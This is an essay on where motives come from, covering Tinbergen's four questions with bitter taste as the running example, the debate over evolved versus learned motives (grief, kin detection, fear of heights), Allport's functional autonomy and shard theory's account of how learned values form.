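# Evolved and learned motives, and how a mind of many parts can act as one agent

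## What it means to ask where a motive comes from

A motive is an internal state that people cite to explain why an individual acts towards some outcome. Hunger explains a search for food, and fear explains flight. Biologists, psychologists and philosophers have long disagreed about where motives come from and what kind of thing they are, and artificial intelligence researchers now meet the same disagreements when they describe what a trained machine is trying to do. A motive may come from natural selection, from the individual's own learning, or from both. A word like "hunger" might name one thing inside an animal that causes its behaviour, or it might only summarise a pattern in what the animal does. People and animals usually have several motives at once, often in conflict, yet observers treat each person or animal as a single agent, something that acts as a whole in pursuit of aims.

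Early work on the origins of motives was disorderly. Between 1900 and 1920, authors in the United States and England published more than 600 books and articles on instinct, the older name for a built-in psychological trait, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009). Their counts of human instincts ranged from two to 110. William James's 1890 list of about forty included cleanliness and an impulse to conceal love affairs. Critics complained that a writer could use the word to mean that an act was automatic or that the individual had inherited it, and switch between the two meanings without noticing.

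### Four answers to one "why?"

A two-year-old takes a mouthful of broccoli, pulls a face and pushes the plate away. "Because it tastes bitter" is a good explanation, but there are others compatible with it. The standard way to sort them comes from *On aims and methods of Ethology* (1963) by Niko Tinbergen, a founder of ethology, the biological study of behaviour. Tinbergen took three problems from the biologist Julian Huxley (causation, survival value and evolution) and added a fourth, ontogeny, the development of behaviour within one life. *Tinbergen's four questions* (Nesse, 2018) arranges the four in a grid. It separates proximate questions, which concern the individual, from evolutionary questions, which concern its lineage. Questions of either kind can be about a sequence of changes or about the trait in a single form.

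| | A sequence of changes | A single form |
|---|---|---|
| **Proximate** | Ontogeny: how did this child come to refuse bitter food? | Mechanism (Tinbergen's "causation"): what in the child's body produces the refusal now? |
| **Evolutionary** | Ancestral history: how did the refusal of bitter food arise and change in the child's ancestors? | Survival value: how has refusing bitter food affected survival and reproduction? |

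The mechanism begins on the tongue, where some cells in the taste buds carry bitter receptors, proteins of which humans have about 25 working kinds. Behrens and Schaefer (2025), in *Bitter taste receptors*, trace what happens when a bitter molecule binds to one. A chain of reactions raises the calcium level inside the cell, the cell's voltage changes, and it releases ATP, a chemical messenger that excites a nerve fibre. Three cranial nerves carry the signal to the brainstem. It then passes through the thalamus to the taste region of the cortex and on to the orbitofrontal cortex, where taste and smell are combined. Children differ at the first step, because the gene for one receptor, TAS2R38, has a working and a non-working variant. This receptor responds to a family of compounds found in cabbage and its relatives. About 30 to 40 per cent of white Europeans and Americans cannot taste these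 compounds, compared with 5 to 15 per cent of Japanese people.

The child's own history supplies a different kind of answer. *Early Eating Behaviours and Food Acceptance Revisited*, a review of infant feeding, describes a distinct aversion to bitterness at birth, but *Epigenetics and Modulations of Early Flavor Experiences* cites work by Kajiura and colleagues in which infants were indifferent to bitterness in their first days and rejected it markedly only from about two weeks. Later meals also matter. *How Infants and Young Children Learn About Food*, a systematic review, summarises a German experiment in which Maier and colleagues offered 49 infants, about seven months old, a vegetable they liked and a vegetable they disliked on alternate days for 16 days. After the eighth exposure, there was no detectable difference in how much of each the infants ate. At the nine-month follow-up, 63 per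 cent of the once-disliked vegetables counted as liked. The experiment shows that refusals change with experience, but not that bitterness itself became pleasant, because it measured dislike of a vegetable whatever the reason for it.

A change in eating can also result from either of two changes in the eater. *Innate and acquired tolerance to bitter stimuli in mice* distinguishes bitter tolerance, a weaker reaction whether or not the animal still perceives the bitterness, from bitter acceptance, in which the animal recognises the bitterness and consumes the substance anyway. Either might explain why a child now eats broccoli, and an observer could not tell which just by watching the child eat.

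To explain a child's dislike of bitter tastes by its survival value, we have to look further back than the child's own lifetime. Nearly all plant species make noxious compounds that deter animals from eating them, and as Wooding, Ramirez and Behrens (2021) point out in *Bitter taste receptors*, a bitter taste lets an animal reject such a plant before swallowing much of it. Farming has made this protection mostly redundant. Cassava is an exception, since some of it still contains enough nerve poison to make bitterness a useful warning, but the bitter goitrin in cabbages and their relatives is harmless in the amounts that cultivated plants contain. Bitterness has never been an exact sign of poison. *BitterSweet*, a set of machine-learning models that predict taste from chemical structure, classed 55 per cent of some 580,000 toxic compounds as bitter and 26 per cent as sweet. These are predictions,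 not taste tests, but they suggest that many poisons would not taste bitter. False alarms are also common. *Bitter Taste Perception in BaYaka Hunter‐Gatherers* gives the example of the caffeine in coffee, which is bitter but harmless in small doses. An unreliable warning can still help an animal survive if missing a mouthful of food does little harm and eating a poisonous one does a lot.

Bitter taste has a very long ancestral history. Behrens and Schaefer place the first known bitter receptor gene in cartilaginous fish, the group that includes sharks; jawless fish have none. The number of genes then rose in some lineages and fell in others, reaching 264 in one species of frog and typically zero in whales. The face that the child pulls also has a long history. Human infants gape at bitter solutions, and so do rats. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating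 and hunger* describes many such reactions as homologous across humans, chimpanzees, orangutans, horses, rats and mice, meaning that these species inherited them from a common ancestor. Wooding and colleagues raise the possibility that the receptors first sensed nutrients in the gut and were only later used for taste. If so, the receptors' history began with a different survival benefit from the one that explains why mammals kept a bitter sense.

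*Through Time and Across Traits*, a paper on explanations of human evolution, makes the usual point that the four kinds of answer complement one another, and that many disputes end once people see that they have been answering different questions about the same trait. But the four kinds overlap. Tinbergen knew this, and called his scheme "pragmatic rather than logical". Taborsky (2014), in *Tribute to Tinbergen*, objects that survival value is one of the forces behind evolution and so cannot be a separate alternative to it, and that development has its own mechanisms and survival value. Bitter taste shows how mechanism and development overlap. Mennella, Pepino and colleagues (2010), in *Age modifies the genotype-phenotype relationship for the bitter receptor TAS2R38*, tested 980 people and found that, among those with one working and one non-working copy of the receptor gene, children detected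 a bitter compound at lower concentrations than adults did, so an account of the mechanism has to mention age.

### Motives, tendencies and drives

The infant's gape is a *tendency*, a disposition to act in a certain way in certain situations, whether or not the action aims at anything. Bitter quinine on the tongue produces the gape, and this description doesn't require a goal. Saying that the older child has a *motive* to avoid broccoli goes further, because it explains the child's behavior by reference to an outcome. Such a child would probably try other means when the first one fails, such as turning away, hiding the food under the potatoes or bargaining.

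Explaining behaviour by a *drive* assumes still more, namely that a single internal variable, such as hunger, governs many behaviours at once. Someone can explain the child's refusal by a motive without believing in a drive behind it. Tinbergen once held a view of this kind about drives. *Niko Tinbergen and questions of instinct* (Beer, 2020) recounts that Tinbergen's 1951 book, *The Study of Instinct*, presented instinct as a built-in motivational system that works rather like a hydraulic mechanism. Critics found the model physiologically implausible, and Tinbergen largely conceded the point.

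A trait is *evolved* if it is present because natural selection favoured it, meaning that ancestors with the trait left more descendants than those without it. An *adaptation* is a trait that selection shaped because of an effect it had in past environments. It need not still have that effect. A child's aversion to bitterness could be an adaptation against plant poisons even if all the child's food comes from a supermarket. An inherited trait is not necessarily evolved. A child can inherit the non-working variant of the bitter-taste receptor gene TAS2R38 from both parents whether or not selection ever favoured that variant.

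*Learned* means produced or altered by the individual's own experience through learning, which is narrower than "due to the environment". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the water flea *Daphnia pulex*, which grows defensive armour if it detects chemical traces of predators while it develops. The environment determines whether the flea grows armour, but the flea has not learned it. Under these definitions, a motive can be both evolved and learned. For example, selection may have favoured the refusal of bitter food, and eight servings of a vegetable may have weakened it. People disagree about whether anyone can then say how much of the motive comes from each, and this question was close to the centre of the dispute between the ethologist Konrad Lorenz and the psychologist Daniel Lehrman. The word "innate" doesn't help settle it, because scientists have never agreed on a definition.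 By 1963 Tinbergen thought that applying the word to behaviour was "heuristically harmful".

### Reward, value and utility

*Reward* is a signal that strengthens whatever preceded it in a learning system. In reinforcement learning, the theory of such systems, an agent meets a situation, acts, receives a reward (a number, possibly negative) and finds itself in a new situation. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. Its *value estimate* is a forecast of the total reward from a given situation onwards, usually with later rewards counting for less. In a common version of the theory, the agent corrects the forecast V(s) for a situation s by adding α × [r + γV(s′) − V(s)], where r is the reward received, s′ is the next situation, γ is a discount between 0 and 1, and α sets how far one experience moves the forecast. The term in brackets is the gap between what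 the agent expected and what it got. For example, if a learner forecasts −1 for a spoonful of broccoli, the spoonful yields +0.2, and nothing of value follows, then with α at 0.1 the forecast rises to −0.88. If someone keeps offering broccoli, then after many spoonfuls the forecast approaches 0.2, and a policy that favours higher forecasts will begin to accept it. Reward and value can differ, because a learner may seek out a situation that yields no reward itself if it forecasts reward afterwards.

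A *utility function* is a concept from the theory of choice, not the theory of learning. It assigns a number to every outcome, so that the agent prefers one outcome to another exactly when its number is higher. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent compares options by expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Suppose carrots have utility 1 for a child, an empty plate 0.4 and broccoli 0. A covered dish with an even chance of carrots or broccoli has an expected utility of 0.5, so the child prefers it to the empty plate. If the chance of carrots falls to 0.3, the expected utility also falls to 0.3, and the child prefers the empty plate. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that any agent whose preferences among gambles satisfy a few consistency conditions chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some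 utility function. A child who prefers carrots to peas, peas to bread and bread to carrots violates these conditions and has no utility function, because the number for carrots would have to be higher than itself. The theorem concerns only the pattern of choices and implies nothing about whether the agent has the numbers anywhere in its head.

### Origin, cause and combination

Tinbergen's scheme applies to a trait that somebody has already picked out. "This child's dislike of bitter food" may turn out not to be one thing, however, and the child has other motives besides. So three questions need separate treatment:

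- **Origin:** what did natural selection and learning each do to put the motive there?
- **Cause:** does one internal state produce the various acts that the motive's name covers, or is the name a convenient summary of several states at work?
- **Combination:** how do several motives, which may conflict, produce the conduct of one agent? Some theorists describe the parts as subagents, each with an aim of its own.

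People have confused a label for a group of acts with a claim about how fixed those acts are. In 1919, the psychologist Knight Dunlap had no objection to grouping activities under "instincts" as long as everyone understood the groups as just a way to classify them. But he objected when one author inferred from a "pugnacious instinct" that war would always be necessary.

Suppose a girl refuses broccoli, grapefruit and cough syrup because of a single state in her brain, a dislike of bitterness. Weakening that state would make her readier to take all three. Selection may have given it its original strength, and a year of family dinners may have reduced it, but it is still one cause despite its mixed origins. Her brother refuses the same three things, but he dislikes the bitterness only of the broccoli. He is wary of grapefruit because it is new to him, and he cannot stand the texture of the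 syrup. Even if all three of his reactions are evolved and unaffected by learning, "his dislike of bitter food" does not name a single cause, and removing one of these reactions would leave the other two in place.

Suppose a parent promises both children pudding if they finish the broccoli. Each child dislikes broccoli, wants the pudding and perhaps wants to please the parent. Someone could know where each of these motives came from, and that each is a single state, without knowing whether the strongest will win, whether the weaker ones can together outweigh it, or whether the child will find a way to serve several at once, such as swallowing the broccoli quickly with a lot of water. Nobody could infer the motives' origins from the outcome either, because the girl and her brother might resolve the conflict in the same way even if their motives had come from different sources.

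## The view that evolved motives can be told apart from learned ones

Some writers hold that motives have definite origins, and that a careful observer can find out whether past natural selection on ancestors or present activity in the brain produced a given behaviour. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, defended this position in 2009 in an exchange with the economist Robin Hanson, who often explains everyday behaviour as an attempt to impress other people. Yudkowsky objected that "people do X to signal Y" has two meanings. It can mean that people expect, consciously or not, that X will signal Y. It can also mean that X signalled Y in the past, that ancestors who did X left more descendants as a result, and that people now do X whether or not it signals anything.

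### Does the behaviour change when circumstances change?

Yudkowsky keeps the meanings apart because a brain can redo its calculations when the situation changes, whereas the results of past selection stay fixed throughout an individual's life. A participant in the discussion compared this to two machines that answer the question "what is 2 + 3?" One prints 5 whenever someone presses the button, because its builder knew which question people would ask. The other is a calculator, which adds the numbers. If somebody asks for 11 + 7 instead, the first machine still prints 5, while the calculator gives 18.

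Yudkowsky's example is the hypothesis that managers are rude to subordinates to signal high status. Suppose this rudeness is an evolved tendency that certain cues set off, with no desire for status behind it. High-status men might then be ruder to lower-status men when more desirable women are watching, for example, without being aware of it. They might also be just as rude when they post anonymously online, where rudeness can't raise their status, or even ruder, because anonymity protects their reputation. If managers instead want status and expect rudeness to bring it, styles of rudeness should differ between cultures, as clothes and jewellery do, and managers should be rudest in front of the people they most want to impress.

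These predictions differ and could be tested, but the test wouldn't quite separate evolved motives from learned ones. If managers are rude as a means to status, the desire for status may itself have evolved, as Yudkowsky assumes. Selection would then help explain the rudeness on either reading, and the test would show only whether the brain works out the rudeness afresh or produces it automatically. A failure to adjust wouldn't show that the rudeness evolved, either, because a manager who picked it up from a former boss and is now rude out of habit might also be rude on an anonymous forum. To find out whether a fixed response was selected for or learned, we need evidence about the individual's past, such as that from deprivation experiments, in which researchers raise animals without the relevant experience.

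### Parental grief and reproductive value

Yudkowsky's favourite evidence is a study of parental grief that Charles Crawford, Brenda Salter and Kerry Jang published in 1989. He discusses it in *An Especially Elegant Evolutionary Psychology Experiment*, starting from a summary by the journalist Robert Wright. Canadian adults imagined the deaths of children of various ages and judged which deaths would cause a parent the greatest sense of loss. Estimated grief rose with the child's age until just before adolescence and then began to fall. The researchers compared this curve with curves of reproductive value, which is roughly the number of offspring an individual of a given age can still expect to have. Estimated grief correlated at 0.64 with reproductive value in modern Canada, and at 0.92 with reproductive value among the !Kung, a hunter-gatherer people of southern Africa.

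Reproductive value rises during childhood because some children die before they can reproduce. Suppose everyone who reaches 15 goes on to have four children. If half of all newborns die before that age, newborns will have two children on average. If 99 per cent survive, the average is 3.96, and reproductive value barely rises before adulthood. After childhood, it falls in every population as people use up their fertile years.

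Yudkowsky argues that if parents' grief depended on an estimate of lost descendants, even an unconscious one, it would follow the Canadian figures, because those apply to Canadian children. Since it follows the !Kung figures, he concludes that parents make no such estimate. Selection shaped grief when people lived as hunter-gatherers, and modern parents inherited the result: they care about their children for the children's own sake. He adds that he would be very disturbed to learn that parents did not grieve for a child they believed to be sterile.

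The study is weaker evidence than it appears, because its correlation is across ten ages, not across people. The respondents chose which of two deaths would cause more grief. The researchers turned these choices into one grief score for each of ten ages, from one day to 50 years, and correlated the ten scores with ten reproductive values. Yudkowsky gives the sample as 221 people, and a reader who went through the original paper counted 436. We can't judge the correlation by either figure, because more respondents would make each score more exact but wouldn't add to the ten points.

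Ten points on one smooth curve can easily correlate with ten points on another. For example, one curve might start at 50 at birth, rise in a straight line to 100 at age 10 and fall in a straight line to zero at age 50, while a second differs only in peaking at age 20. Measured at the ten ages in the grief study, the two curves still have a correlation of 0.86. So from a correlation of 0.92 we can conclude that grief and !Kung reproductive value both rise and then fall, but we can learn little about why.

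The gap between 0.92 and 0.64 is open to the same doubt. Far fewer children die in Canada than among the !Kung, so the Canadian curve should be flatter in childhood. Anything that led people to rate a ten-year-old's death as worse than a newborn's would bring the grief curve closer to the !Kung curve. The respondents may have thought, for example, that the parent of a ten-year-old has had ten years to grow attached, and that a 30-year-old no longer needs looking after. They could have learned to think so from the people around them.

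The study also asked people to imagine the grief. Yudkowsky argues, reasonably, that the grief a parent expects to feel makes the parent protect the child, while grief after a death comes too late to save anyone. However, the study asked adults in general, so it measured what people believe about parents' feelings.

Studies of real bereavement partly support the rise and fall of grief with a child's age. According to a course text from Lumen Learning, Archer found in 1999 that grief increased with the child's age up to 17 and then declined. That peak is several years later than the one the Canadians gave. White and Fessler (2013), in *Evolutionizing grief*, cite research in which the loss of adolescent children was among the most painful. None of this work repeats the comparison with the !Kung.

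Littlefield and Rushton (1986), in *When a Child Dies*, collected ratings from 263 bereaved parents and found more grief for healthy children than for unhealthy ones. If that is a response to the child's prospects, grief depends on current facts about the individual child, although it may not depend on national birth and death rates. But parents of a sick child have often had time to prepare. In *Grieving Together*, a study of 229 bereaved couples, parents who had expected the loss were grieving less at the first survey, six months after the death.

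Selection may not even have shaped grief as a response to death. White and Fessler describe a theory in which the pain of separation evolved because it drives people to find a missing partner or relative, and grief for the dead is an unavoidable by-product. On that theory, the amount of grief would depend on the strength of the attachment, and selection need not have adjusted it to the reproductive value of a dead child.

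Hanson pointed out that even if the !Kung curve is the right one, it rules out only parents who track reproductive value accurately, and love for the child's own sake is not the only remaining explanation. Another participant suggested that Canadians might be unconsciously estimating reproductive value with a method that suits hunter-gatherers, and so getting it wrong. In this study, parents whose brains calculated from fixed, outdated figures would behave the same as parents whose brains didn't calculate at all.

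### Why learning cannot supply every motive

The grief study is an attempt to identify an evolved motive by its fit with past conditions. A more general argument is that some motives must be evolved because no learner could have acquired them. Tooby, Cosmides and Barrett (2005), in *Resolving the Debate on Innate Ideas*, begin with a requirement for any theory of learning. It must describe a procedure that would produce the abilities people acquire, using the information their surroundings provide, without also producing abilities people never acquire. A procedure that simply learned to fear local causes of injury should make children in American cities afraid of cars, stoves and stairs. Those fears rarely develop, whereas fears of snakes, spiders and the dark often do.

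Earlier arguments of this kind were mostly about language. Tooby and colleagues think they never settled the matter because the patterns of grammar seem to be present in the sentences children hear, so a sceptic can always hope that somebody will invent a general learning procedure that can find them. Value can't be found this way, because it isn't a property of the object alone. The same infant is something to care for, something to eat, a place to live or an obstacle to walk around, depending on the animal that encounters it. A man's wife and daughter see the same face but want different things from him.

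The argument starts from the claim that the senses deliver facts about an object but not its value to the observer. Logic, association and induction work the same way on any subject and can only rearrange or extend what they receive, so they cannot produce values unless they are given some. This applies David Hume's eighteenth-century point that no "ought" follows from an "is" to the design of a learner. Animals do acquire new values, as when a place where they have found food becomes attractive, but they derive these from values they already had. These derivations must start somewhere, so every animal that wants anything must have a core of values, or of procedures for assigning value, that it did not learn.

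The rule described earlier for updating value estimates has the same structure, since it does not determine what the reward r should be. If r were zero for every event and all the value estimates started at zero, the learner could map its surroundings perfectly and still have no preference for one place over another.

This part of the argument seems sound, but a single built-in reward would satisfy it. Tooby and colleagues recognise this. They think no one can sensibly dispute that a built-in core exists, and say the real debate is about its size. To measure it, they take two areas of life and ask whether the standards for choosing well in both could develop from the same starting values. Someone who chose foods for their kindness, or friends for their flavour and calories, would choose badly, so Tooby and colleagues give food and friendship separate starting values. Walking needs no motive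 of its own, because animals walk to get other things, but something has to register effort, or we couldn't explain why a person will walk ten feet for a reward but not ten miles. The researchers count many separate areas, including food, sexual attraction, parenting, kinship, disease, predators and snakes.

The comparison of food with friends shows that adults judge the two by different standards, but not that both sets of standards were there from the start. An infant that enjoyed sweetness and being held might learn most of its later tastes in food and company from those two pleasures. Tooby and colleagues themselves expect selection to have built in only as much as was needed. They suggest that sexual preference could in principle begin from one simple cue that separates males from females, with the rich adult concepts developing later. But they think the evidence on human attraction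 points to many more built-in criteria. According to shard theory, a recent account of how brains come to have values, a few built-in rewards are enough.

Tooby and colleagues also doubt that children get their values from other people, partly because an observer sees what someone chose but not the options that person rejected, which is too little information to work out the values behind the choice. They add that people often want things that those around them discourage or punish. Adolescents in religious schools, for example, frequently ignore what their teachers say about premarital sex. They argue that a motive the social world opposes cannot have come from it. This conclusion is hasty, because a pupil's social world includes friends and films as well as teachers, and a forbidden act can be rewarding in itself.

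In their account, experience affects even the motives they are sure are evolved. In their model of the fear of snakes, selection has supplied a rough way to recognise a snake and a rule that makes a close snake worse than a distant one. An injury then increases the fear sharply, and harmless encounters probably wear it down. Seeing another member of the species show fear of a snake also increases it, but seeing the same fear shown towards a rabbit does not create a fear of rabbits. When they call such a system "innate", they mean that it develops reliably across the species' normal range of environments, not that genes determine it or that the environment matters less.

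### Kin detection: an evolved rule with learned inputs

Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, studied a motive of this mixed kind. Genes that lead their bearers to help close relatives can spread, because relatives tend to carry copies of the same genes. But mating with close relatives tends to produce less healthy offspring. Selection should therefore have favoured people who helped their brothers and sisters and felt no sexual interest in them. Nobody can see genetic relatedness, so the brain has to estimate it from cues. It could not have learned these cues by checking which ones predict relatedness, because it would already have to know who its relatives were. Lieberman and colleagues conclude that selection must have supplied the cues.

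In the proposed model, the brain uses two cues to identify siblings. An older child can see its mother caring for a newborn, which is strong evidence that the newborn is a sibling. A younger child was not yet alive when its older siblings were newborns, so it has to rely on how long it lives with them while growing up. The brain combines these cues into one estimate of relatedness for each familiar person, the "kinship index", which governs both willingness to help that person and aversion to sex with them.

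More than 600 people reported in surveys how many favours they had done for each sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to donate a kidney to that sibling. They also rated how disgusting they found the idea of sexual contact with a sibling and how wrong they considered incest between other people. Among participants who had not seen their mother caring for the sibling as a newborn, those who had lived with the sibling longer reported more altruism, more disgust and stronger moral opposition to incest. When they had seen this, altruism and aversion were high, and none of the measures varied with the number of years they had lived together.

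For older siblings, who could have had both cues, the correlation between the maternal cue and altruism fell from 0.32 to 0.22 after the researchers controlled for years together. The correlation between years together and altruism fell from 0.24 to 0.04 after they controlled for the maternal cue. The maternal cue also cancelled the effect of years together on sexual aversion. We would expect this pattern if the brain first combines the cues into a single estimate. If each cue acted separately on altruism and on sexual aversion, their effects should add up.

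This study was correlational, and Lieberman and colleagues grant that some unidentified cue, closely correlated with theirs, might be responsible for the results. Their measure of the maternal cue is also indirect. Participants scored 1 if they had lived with the sibling from the sibling's birth and were certain that they shared a biological mother. There was no record of what participants had seen as children, so the measure of an unconscious cue includes a conscious belief.

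The altruism results have held up well. Sznycer, De Smet and colleagues tested six samples from California, Hawaii, Dominica, Belgium and Argentina in *Coresidence Duration and Cues of Maternal Investment Regulate Sibling Altruism Across Cultures* (2016). Altruism increased with years together in all six samples when the maternal cue was absent, significantly in five, but years together had no effect in any sample when the cue was present. People were as altruistic towards younger half-siblings who shared their mother as towards younger full siblings. They were no more altruistic towards younger half-siblings who shared only their father than towards step-siblings. We'd expect this from a rule that responds to the mother's care and not to relatedness itself. Sznycer and colleagues do not rule out a common cultural inheritance as the explanation, because even Dominica has had centuries of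 European influence.

The evidence on incest is less consistent. Lieberman and colleagues found that moral opposition increased with the time spent living with a sibling of the opposite sex, but not of the same sex. *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion* reports the reverse from a small dataset. Luo (2011), in *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?*, confirmed the importance of the maternal cue but found that, among men without it, aversion was stronger in those within about three years of their sister's age. Luo takes this as support for an early sensitive period, whereas Lieberman and colleagues had argued that the total number of years siblings live together matters more than the age at which they start.

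Whether these motives pass Yudkowsky's test of being "recomputed when circumstances change" depends on which circumstance changes. In the 2007 study, years of living together predicted altruism and aversion better than beliefs about relatedness did, even for siblings whom participants knew to be adopted or step-siblings. In Israeli kibbutzim, unrelated children who grew up in the same peer group developed sexual aversions to one another. Knowing the facts about relatedness therefore seems not to cancel the motive, which makes it look like a fixed product of selection. But the motive does change with a few more years in the same house, which makes it look like something the brain is still working out. Beliefs may also have some effect, since Sznycer and colleagues found that in most of their analyses beliefs predicted altruism independently of the cues.

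A woman's aversion to a particular man she grew up with is both evolved and learned, in the senses used here. Selection favoured such aversions, and her childhood determined that this one would be directed at him.

### The fear of heights

Anna Salamon, who later co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, raised a similar difficulty in the 2009 discussion, using the example of the fear of heights. People acquire this fear easily, which she attributed to selection. But it also depends partly on what a person consciously believes about the danger of a particular cliff, and partly on whether they have had a bad fall, even if they know that the present height is different and harmless. Salamon asked whether such a fear is a basic preference, a means to the goal of avoiding injury, or a kind of belief that selection put there and experience revises. She accepted that the genetic instructions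 produced by evolution are clearly different from what happens as they develop into a particular brain with particular experiences, but she couldn't see how to use that difference to divide up a person's purposes.

Hanson's objection was more practical. He agreed that people can distinguish strategies that selection worked out from those that a brain works out, consciously or unconsciously. But he thought that most actions probably owe a good deal to all three sources, and that we often want to discuss an action without knowing how much each contributed. He therefore wanted general words that don't specify the source, and expected people to use them more than the specific ones.

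Yudkowsky replied to Salamon that she had shown that human minds are messy, but not that their kind of messiness is hard to tell from evolution's. He told Hanson that he could distinguish two hypotheses even with no evidence to decide between them. The most neutral wording he could think of was that rudeness is "optimized" to signal high status, and he doubted that anyone could test this without saying something about how signalling produced the rudeness. He asked, for example, whether anonymity would make people more or less rude. Hanson answered that a strong wish to tell the difference is not evidence about which explanation is true.

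Yudkowsky is right that selection and learning are two processes, and that confusing them leads to bad predictions, such as that parents will stop caring about a child who can't have children. But his reply doesn't answer Salamon's objection, because she had already granted that the processes are distinct. Her objection was about the motives they produce, and both processes can contribute to the same motive. In kin detection, the contributions can't be separated into an evolved part and a learned part, because selection supplied a rule for responding to experience.

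We can still investigate such a motive piece by piece. Someone could put a railing at the edge of Salamon's cliff and see whether the fear decreases, or compare people who have fallen with people who haven't. We could learn what the fear responds to in this way without deciding whether the fear as a whole is evolved or learned. The rude manager may likewise have an evolved desire for status, a habit from an earlier job and a shrewd idea of who is watching. If the manager becomes politer on an anonymous forum, we learn that part of the rudeness depended on the audience. The remaining rudeness could have come from selection or from the earlier job.

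## The view that learning builds most motives from a few built-in rewards

In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), the American psychologist Gordon Allport argued that something a person first does as a means can become an end in itself and outlast the need it once served. He called this "functional autonomy" and believed that most adult motives develop this way. For example, a manager who picked up rudeness from a former boss may stay rude long after it has stopped being useful.

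Many psychologists of the time traced every adult motive to a short list of instincts or needs. William McDougall, for example, derived the collector's enthusiasm, the philanthropist's kindness and the mother's care from a single parental instinct. Allport agreed that every motive starts somewhere, probably in the bodily tensions of infancy, but he thought it stops depending on that origin as a person matures: "Whatever bond remains, is historical, not functional." A man who first went to sea to earn a living may still long for it after he has become a rich banker. A good workman feels compelled to do careful work even when it costs him money. A mother who never wanted her child may at first look after it only because she fears the neighbours or the law, but come to love it through caring for it.

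These anecdotes have other possible explanations. For example, people may have evolved a tendency to become attached to any infant they care for. But Allport also cited experiments on rats. Rats that would learn a habit only when hungry often kept performing it when full. Rats trained on a long, difficult path kept using it for a time after they had learned a short one. Olson put collodion, a liquid that dries to a film, on rats' ears, and the rats tried to clean it off. A month after the experiment began, the ears showed no irritation under a microscope, but the rats were still making many cleaning movements. So a habit can persist for weeks after its cause is gone, though none of these experiments shows that it can persist for life.

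McDougall objected that if practice turned means into motives, the most practised skills should be the most motivating, yet being good at walking or getting dressed doesn't make people want to do it. Allport replied that a skill motivates people only while they are still mastering it. A child learning to walk will walk for its own sake, and a new driver is eager to master the car, but both lose interest once the skill is automatic. Art, science and love can keep people interested for life because nobody perfects them.

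Under the rule for updating value estimates, some learned wants may also last because the person no longer acts on them. Suppose the sailor's estimate for going to sea is 10, from the years when it earned him a living. If he kept sailing without reward, then with α at 0.1 the estimate would fall by a tenth on each voyage, to about 1.2 after 20 voyages. But as a banker in the city, he never makes the voyages that would correct the estimate, so it stays at 10. The workman is harder to explain, because he does careful work every day. Either something still rewards him, such as a built-in pleasure in doing things well, or his motive doesn't depend on a forecast of reward.

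### The baby and the juice pouch

Allport did not explain how the brain turns a means into an end. In 2022, the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner published shard theory, which attempts to explain this. According to David Udell's overview, *Shard Theory*, a newborn's genes fix the reward circuitry in its subcortex, the inner part of the brain, while the connections in its neocortex, the outer part, start out random. The neocortex then learns from sensory input and from the rewards that the subcortex produces.

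Pope and Turner's example is a baby who tastes juice. Sugar on the tongue triggers a built-in reward, which strengthens whatever computations in the brain had just led to the juice. If the baby had seen a juice pouch and grabbed it, the reward makes grabbing more likely the next time a pouch is in view. It has much less effect on what the baby does when no pouch is in view, because the strengthened computations depended on seeing one. Later rewards strengthen other steps that lead to juice, such as turning towards a pouch or crawling round a chair to reach it.

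Meanwhile, the brain learns to predict what it will see and hear, and so builds a model of the world. The computations that deal with juice can then use this model, so the child can look for a pouch that is out of sight. Pope and Turner call such a group of computations a *shard*. When the child is choosing what to do, the juice shard raises the chance that the child will pick a plan that leads to juice, which Pope and Turner describe as "bidding" for that plan. Other shards may bid for different plans, so the brain needs some way to choose among them.

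In this account, the child wants juice, not reward. Reward strengthened the computations, but they are about juice pouches and where to find them. The account is therefore a detailed proposal for how functional autonomy might work, because a shard can keep influencing plans when no reward follows, at least until new experience weakens it.

Shard theory predicts that motives will depend heavily on context. One defender pointed to the experiments in which people obeyed cruel orders from a man in a lab coat. If people were rewarded in the past for deferring to those who looked like authorities, the lab coat should make them more likely to defer. This prediction is correct, but it does little to support shard theory over older theories of conditioning, which make it too. *Shard theory*, a later essay on whether the theory is true of humans, notes the similarity. It also objects that shard theory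 leaves out top-down influences on learning, which may make what people value less tied to particular contexts. For example, someone who reads that a brand of juice is contaminated may immediately stop wanting it in every context, even if it has never tasted bad to them.

### What genes can point to

Turner argues against the idea that genes build in the more complicated motives directly, using a comparison with artificial neural networks. Suppose a network's makers want it to value trees. After training, the network will probably represent trees internally, but before training nobody can say which of its parts will carry that representation. The makers therefore can't write a rule in advance that finds the tree concept and attaches a reward to it. Turner argues that the same problem applies to genes and the human brain. If people learn the concept of death, and it ends up in different neurons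 in different people, genes can't specify a circuit that detects thoughts of death and makes them frightening. He thinks the same is true of detecting thoughts about family, about cheating on a partner or about someone's higher status.

However, genes can specify a circuit that responds to the senses, because the nerve cells that carry sensory signals are in predictable places. Turner allows for a built-in detector for cute faces that takes input from the retina and produces a reward. He infers that anything built in must be fairly simple, and that complicated motives are learned on top of it.

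A fixed circuit could find learned concepts if they reliably formed in roughly the same places, but Turner replies that the brains of people born blind develop very different functional areas. If concern for others depended on a circuit that detected the concept of a person in the place where sighted people have it, people born blind should lack that concern. In 2022 he gave a 3 to 8 per cent chance that genes have access to several interesting mental events of this kind. He raised it to 30 per cent in October 2024, after researchers found a way to train artificial networks so that what they learn ends up roughly where the researchers want it. He thought genes might do something similar.

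So the argument is that direct access is unlikely, not impossible. Genes might still make nearly everyone afraid of death indirectly, for example through built-in reactions to pain, heights and suffocation that people later connect with dying.

### A part that learns and a part that steers

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, has a more detailed theory of the indirect route. He divides the brain into two subsystems. One, which includes the cortex, learns from scratch. The other, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, steers this learning with built-in signals, including rewards. A subsystem that learns from scratch, in his sense, can still begin with some structure. In the discussion of Geoffrey Miller's *The heritability of human values* (2022), Byrnes says that the large-scale wiring of the cortex is mostly or entirely innate and biases each region towards learning certain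 kinds of pattern, though the patterns themselves still have to be learned.

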